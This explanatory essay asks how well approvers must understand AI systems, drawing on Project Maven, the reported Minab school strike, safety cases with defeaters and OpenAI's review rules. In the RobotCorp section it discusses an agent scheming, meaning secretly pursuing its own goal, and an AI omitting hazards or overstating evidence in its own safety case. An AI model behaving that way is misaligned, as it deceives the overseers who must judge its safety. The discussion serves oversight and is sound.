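Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses AI to find and identify objects in images and video. The targeting system that grew out of it, with software from Palantir, combines these detections with other intelligence and helps staff turn them into targets, but doesn't release weapons itself.

Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Bloomberg, 2024) reported that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Its appeal was speed, and one targeting officer estimated that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it.

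The two percentages measure how often analysts and software recognise a tank: out of 1,000 tanks, the analysts recognise 840 and the software 600. They do not measure how often either would mistake a bus for a tank, which is the error that puts the people on the bus at risk. They also do not show how well analysts do when they work with the software. Analysts might correct most of its errors, or the software's labels might influence what they see. At 80 targets an hour an officer has 45 seconds for each, compared with two minutes at 30 an hour.

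The figures also describe the software of 2024. Palantir and the Pentagon have had two years to improve it, so 60 per cent is not a reliable estimate of Maven's accuracy in a later war, though outsiders have no better one.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but each may have received more attention than that, because many people work on targets at once and planners may have prepared much of the list before the war.

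One strike in the war hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has an interest in saying so, but no public evidence contradicts it. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

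"Over-reliance on AI" could describe several different failures. An old database entry might have listed the building as a military site, in which case the strike would have hit a school even if a network had recognised the building correctly. Software might have moved that entry up a list without anyone checking its date. Or staff might have had the correct information but approved the target too quickly to use it. A better image classifier would not have prevented any of these failures, and the first could have happened without AI.

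To tell them apart, investigators would need the target's file as it stood that day, the software's output, and a record of who looked at what and for how long. The Pentagon may have all of this. Until it publishes its findings, there isn't enough evidence to determine whether AI was to blame for the strike.

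## How much understanding a decision to deploy requires

The officials who approve an autonomous weapon confirm that its tests, training and legal reviews are in place, but nobody tests what the officials understand. The same is true of civilian AI, where whoever approves a new model relies on a file of results and arguments about a network that nobody fully understands. People disagree about how much of this the approver needs to understand.

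### Performance or reasons

One view is that reliable performance is enough to justify deploying a system. People take paracetamol although pharmacologists still debate how it relieves pain, and surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without fully knowing how they cause unconsciousness. Schwartz takes a similar view of AI in science and considers the demand for explanations short-sighted. He rejects the old saying that people understand an idea only if they can explain it to a child. He argues that a child and a Nobel laureate have nearly the same kind of mind, whereas a machine explaining itself to a person may be more like a person teaching calculus to a cat.

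Medicines support this view less than they seem to. Doctors understand how too much paracetamol damages the liver, and that knowledge helped them find an antidote. Trials also protect only people who are similar to the participants. Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in 1957, had not been properly tested in pregnancy, and it harmed more than 10,000 babies. Its maker had considered it very safe because huge doses didn't kill laboratory animals.

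The other view is that whoever approves a system must understand why people think it is safe in order to be accountable for the decision. Someone who relies on the system's score alone can't explain later why approving it was reasonable, and may not notice when the reasons for thinking it safe no longer apply. This understanding doesn't require knowing what each weight does.

### A library chatbot and a dam

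Suppose a public library wants a chatbot that recommends novels. Librarians check 300 recommendations and find nothing wrong, so the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. If the chatbot invents a book, a reader wastes five minutes and complains. The head librarian can approve it without knowing how the network works, but needs to know what it can access. If the supplier has connected it to borrowers' records, the 300 checks don't test whether it will reveal what someone has been reading.

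Now suppose a river authority wants a network to operate the gates of a dam above a town. The network has done well through three years of ordinary rain, but dangerous floods come about once a century, so there was only a 3 per cent chance of seeing one in that time. Testing the network on simulated floods helps to the extent that the simulator is accurate. The approver also needs other grounds for expecting the gates to be operated safely, such as a separate conventional controller that keeps them within safe limits whatever the network does, and an explanation of why those limits are safe. Without such grounds, the approver should refuse, or let the network only advise the engineers.

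An irreversible use, such as the dam, requires good evidence as well as a person who understands what it supports. An approver could follow the argument perfectly and the dam could still fail because someone had measured the river wrongly.

Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports a warning from OpenAI's leaders that people might struggle to control a future OpenAI system far beyond human understanding, even if its developers had designed it to follow human intentions. They want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and would base the first limit on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Monitoring a model is less demanding than explaining it, but people still have to be able to interpret what the monitors show.

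### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Engineers in safety-critical industries set out their reasons for believing a system is safe in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses how this practice applies to frontier AI. Engineers start with a claim and argue for it by dividing it into smaller claims, until each is small enough to support with evidence. A defeater is a possible fact that would undermine a claim, a step in the argument or a piece of evidence.

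Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, drafted a safety case for an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants a coding agent that runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty, or a loss above $10 million, counted over the lifetime of the robots. The argument divides the allowance by cause:

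| Cause of harm | Allowed probability |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming, meaning that the agent secretly pursues a goal of its own | 1 in 40,000 |

These add up to 1 in 10,000. A scheming agent could do harm through the robots' code or by acting directly on the company's systems, such as its finances. The draft assigns the full 1 in 40,000 to the code, which leaves nothing for direct action. The team hadn't settled this division yet, but an approver should be able to spot this kind of problem.

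Two of the safeguards against harmful code are checks before it enters the product and the robots' physical limits, which software can't override. Suppose the agent writes one harmful change, the checks miss 1 in 200 such changes, and the physical limits fail to contain 1 in 200. The chance of harm is then 1 in 40,000 if the two safeguards fail independently, but 1 in 200 if they fail in the same cases. Anything that links their failures is therefore a serious defeater.

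The draft includes a similar defeater for the checks, which consist of several tools. If the agent helped write the tools, they may all miss the same faults. Another defeater is that switching off the agent doesn't fix faulty code in robots the company has already sold. A summary of the draft lists 18 defeaters, most of them unresolved. An unresolved defeater shows the approver where the argument still needs work, but it doesn't mean the system is unsafe.

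### Four things an approver has to understand

A manager could sign this document without understanding it. Barrett and colleagues explain what such a manager lacks using an account by the philosopher Catherine Elgin. She holds that understanding a subject means being committed to a broad body of connected information that is grounded in fact, is responsive to evidence and supports non-trivial conclusions. A manager who has memorised the figure of 1 in 40,000 but can't work out how a shared weakness would change it doesn't understand the figure.

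The approver has to understand four things:

- the safety justification, meaning the claims, argument and evidence;
- the system in its context, which here includes the agent's permissions, the people who review its code and the places where the robots work;
- the decision, including its purpose and what happens if it is wrong;
- the frame, meaning why the company is considering this decision and not an alternative, such as training its programmers better.

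Barrett and colleagues treat the frame as a condition on the rest, because someone could understand the first three thoroughly and still answer the wrong question.

Every safety argument also relies on simplifications. Physicists often treat gas molecules as points that take up no room. This is false, but it works well at ordinary pressures, and physicists know when it stops working. Elgin calls such a simplification a "felicitous falsehood". The approver has to ask whether each simplification in the safety argument is "true enough" for the decision.

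RobotCorp's draft took four candidate assumptions from a Google DeepMind safety case, including the assumption that human stealth is a fair guide to an AI system's stealth. Three lacked enough evidence and became defeaters, and the team had already replaced the fourth.

The "true enough" standard leaves a lot to judgement. In a second exercise, on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the team accepted that people should model AI systems trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) as seeking power. Other reviewers could reasonably have called that a defeater too.

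No approver can personally reconstruct the whole case for deployment, so Barrett and colleagues distinguish the parts an approver can defend alone from the parts that require relying on others. For the latter, the approver must still know what each part contributes to the case and give reasons to trust the people who produced it. A chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. What would justify trust in the whole chain remains an open question. A similar regress arises when each verifier must also be checked.

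### Five abilities and a list of gaps

The approver shows understanding through five abilities, each with its own tests. These are some of the tests for RobotCorp:

| Ability | Test |
|---|---|
| Reason | With the safety case closed, rebuild the ways in which bad code could lead to harm |
| Explain | Write a page about the risks for a production-line operator, who then has to answer questions correctly |
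| Predict | Say which claims weaken if the reviewers' capacity halves |
| Challenge | Find the errors that an expert has planted in a plausible analysis |
| Revise | Find the smallest change that would restore the case if a key measurement proved unreliable |

In the prediction test, an expert prepares six changes in secret, and the approver has to give a correct or well-reasoned answer for at least five. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the ability to predict will be particularly important to demonstrate. That seems right, since a person can't rehearse an answer about a change they haven't seen, as they could an explanation.

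The approver also keeps a register of what they don't understand. For each item, they record how well they understand it and whether the decision depends on understanding it. If it does, they must learn enough to understand the item, justify relying on someone else, or not decide. In the RobotCorp trial, one person didn't understand at all where the figure of 1 in 10,000 had come from, or what would be lost by declining or delaying, and marked both as things the decision depended on.

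This gives a workable answer to how much an approver must understand, because it permits ignorance only of things that don't affect the decision. Its weakness is that the person with a gap in understanding also judges whether the gap matters. One entry records that only the results of Gemini 2.5 matter to the decision, not its internal architecture, and adds "IIUC" ("if I understand correctly"). Someone who knows the architecture should check an entry like that.

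Approvers also write down any unease. One team member distrusted how complete the oversight argument seemed, because people can feel they understand a good argument before they do.

### What happened in the trial

Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy worked on RobotCorp, an imaginary company, for 12 weeks, playing the expert and the decision-maker. RobotCorp first wanted to deploy the agent for general use and hoped to rely on Google DeepMind's safety case. But that case covered use inside Google, under Google's oversight. The case's reviewers had also assumed that "severe harm" meant more than $1 billion, 100 times RobotCorp's limit.

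The team restricted the agent to product developers and added the checks and physical limits. It then changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls. Barrett and colleagues credit their method with these changes. That is plausible, because an approver who has to examine both the decision and the argument can change either one. But the method's developer supported the team, and the trial had no comparison group doing an ordinary safety review, so it can't show how much the method added. There is also no evidence yet for the new controls.

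Nobody has taken the tests the team devised for decision-makers, so it isn't known whether people who pass make better decisions than people who fail. According to the summary, there are tests of all five abilities for each of the four things to understand, but the appendix lists the revision test for the safety justification as not yet developed. Still, team members noticed gaps in their own understanding when they prepared the statements, even though they had worked on the case directly. A manager who only reads the finished document probably has more gaps.

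### OpenAI's safety reviews

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to have a safety case, a structured safety document, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI recommended that several senior managers review each safety case and that any of them be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. It also recommended that the managers responsible for a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The guidelines didn't cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

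OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before it moves to outside customers. During research, the company relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. Once the model has wider access, the company relies more on the model's own tendency to behave well and on safeguards in the surrounding system.

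The isolation has failed at least once. On 20 September a configuration flaw gave a research model limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Deploying a model in stages reduces how much anyone has to understand at once, because each stage provides evidence for the next while the company can still withdraw the model. Barrett and colleagues recommend gradual deployment for the same reason. Staging works less well for the dam, because a flood may not occur during the early stages.

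OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which the company began rewriting in August 2026, leaves deployment decisions to its leaders. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model.

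Outsiders can read the company's rules, including OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models that fall under Californian and European law. They can compare these rules with the incidents the company discloses and with testimony like Kolter's. To judge whether a particular approval was sound, they would need the safety case, with its evidence and unresolved defeaters. The right of veto also doesn't show that any of the managers understood what they were reviewing. An outside assessor with access to the case could check this by giving the managers the kind of tests devised for RobotCorp.

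AI developers' business customers have a similar problem, since they have to argue that their own products are safe. Barrett and colleagues want developers to give these customers a safety case for the model as a component and state the conditions under which that case holds, as suppliers do in other safety-critical industries.

### When AI writes the safety case

AI can now write an explanation, a proof or a safety argument faster than anyone can read it. This could help people understand more, because a reviewer can ask for an explanation at the right level, ask what would follow if an assumption failed, and have the AI search for objections that people missed. When a small program can check the result, as with the proofs about software libraries, reviewers don't have to trust the AI and can concentrate on whether the specification is right.

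Suppose a safety case has 600 pages and a reviewer needs two minutes for each, or 20 hours in total. If AI rewrites the case every day to match a changing model, the reviewer can't keep up. An AI assistant might identify the 12 pages that changed, which take 24 minutes to read, and a simple file comparison can confirm that the other 588 are the same. But a new sentence on page 40 may weaken an argument on page 310, and a reviewer who lets the assistant decide whether it does is approving the whole case based on reading only the 12 changed pages.

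*Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) warns that automation may produce documents that look coherent but that no one really understands. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. It is much weaker evidence if AI wrote it. A document can also be coherent because of what its writer left out, and AI makes polished prose very easy to produce.

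The danger is greater if the AI system under review helps to write its own case. It could omit hazards, overstate the evidence or make the argument too complicated to follow. Under RobotCorp's draft, nothing the agent writes counts as evidence until someone establishes it independently. Reviewers also first read changes to safety-relevant code without seeing the agent's explanation.

The draft calls for a trial in which one group of reviewers sees the explanations and another doesn't, to compare how many faults each group catches. Companies could run the same trial on safety cases by planting errors in them. AI help extends what reviewers can verify if it leads them to find more of the errors, but not if it only makes them feel more confident.

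### A conference that asks authors to explain themselves

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has begun to test people's understanding directly. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says this is because people can use AI to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or the field, and then can't answer basic questions about their own results.

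Every paper submitted to STOC 2027 needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proofs and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let authors use AI to prepare the slides and edit the recording, but a human author must appear and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The videos stay private. Authors may also use AI in writing the paper, but STOC's *Call for Papers* requires them to disclose any substantive use.

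The organisers thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 submissions. At 25 minutes each, 1,600 videos would last 667 hours, or just under seven hours for each of the 99 programme committee members. Checking whether people understand their own work is therefore practical even at that scale.

A recorded talk is a fairly easy test, though, because an author can rehearse a script that AI wrote and nobody interrupts with a question. The tests for RobotCorp are harder to pass without understanding, because they include changes that the approver hasn't seen and 15 minutes of questioning. The organisers call their new rules experiments, and authors won't hear whether STOC has accepted their papers until 1 February 2027, so it is too early to say how well the videos work.

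A river authority has more reason to test whether the person approving a dam's AI controller understands it than a mathematics journal has to test whether a mathematician understands their own proof, since a correct theorem stays correct even if the mathematician can't explain it. The authority could ask the approver to present the safety case and then answer questions about a flood it doesn't cover. For a library chatbot, such a test would probably take longer than dealing with complaints about the chatbot.
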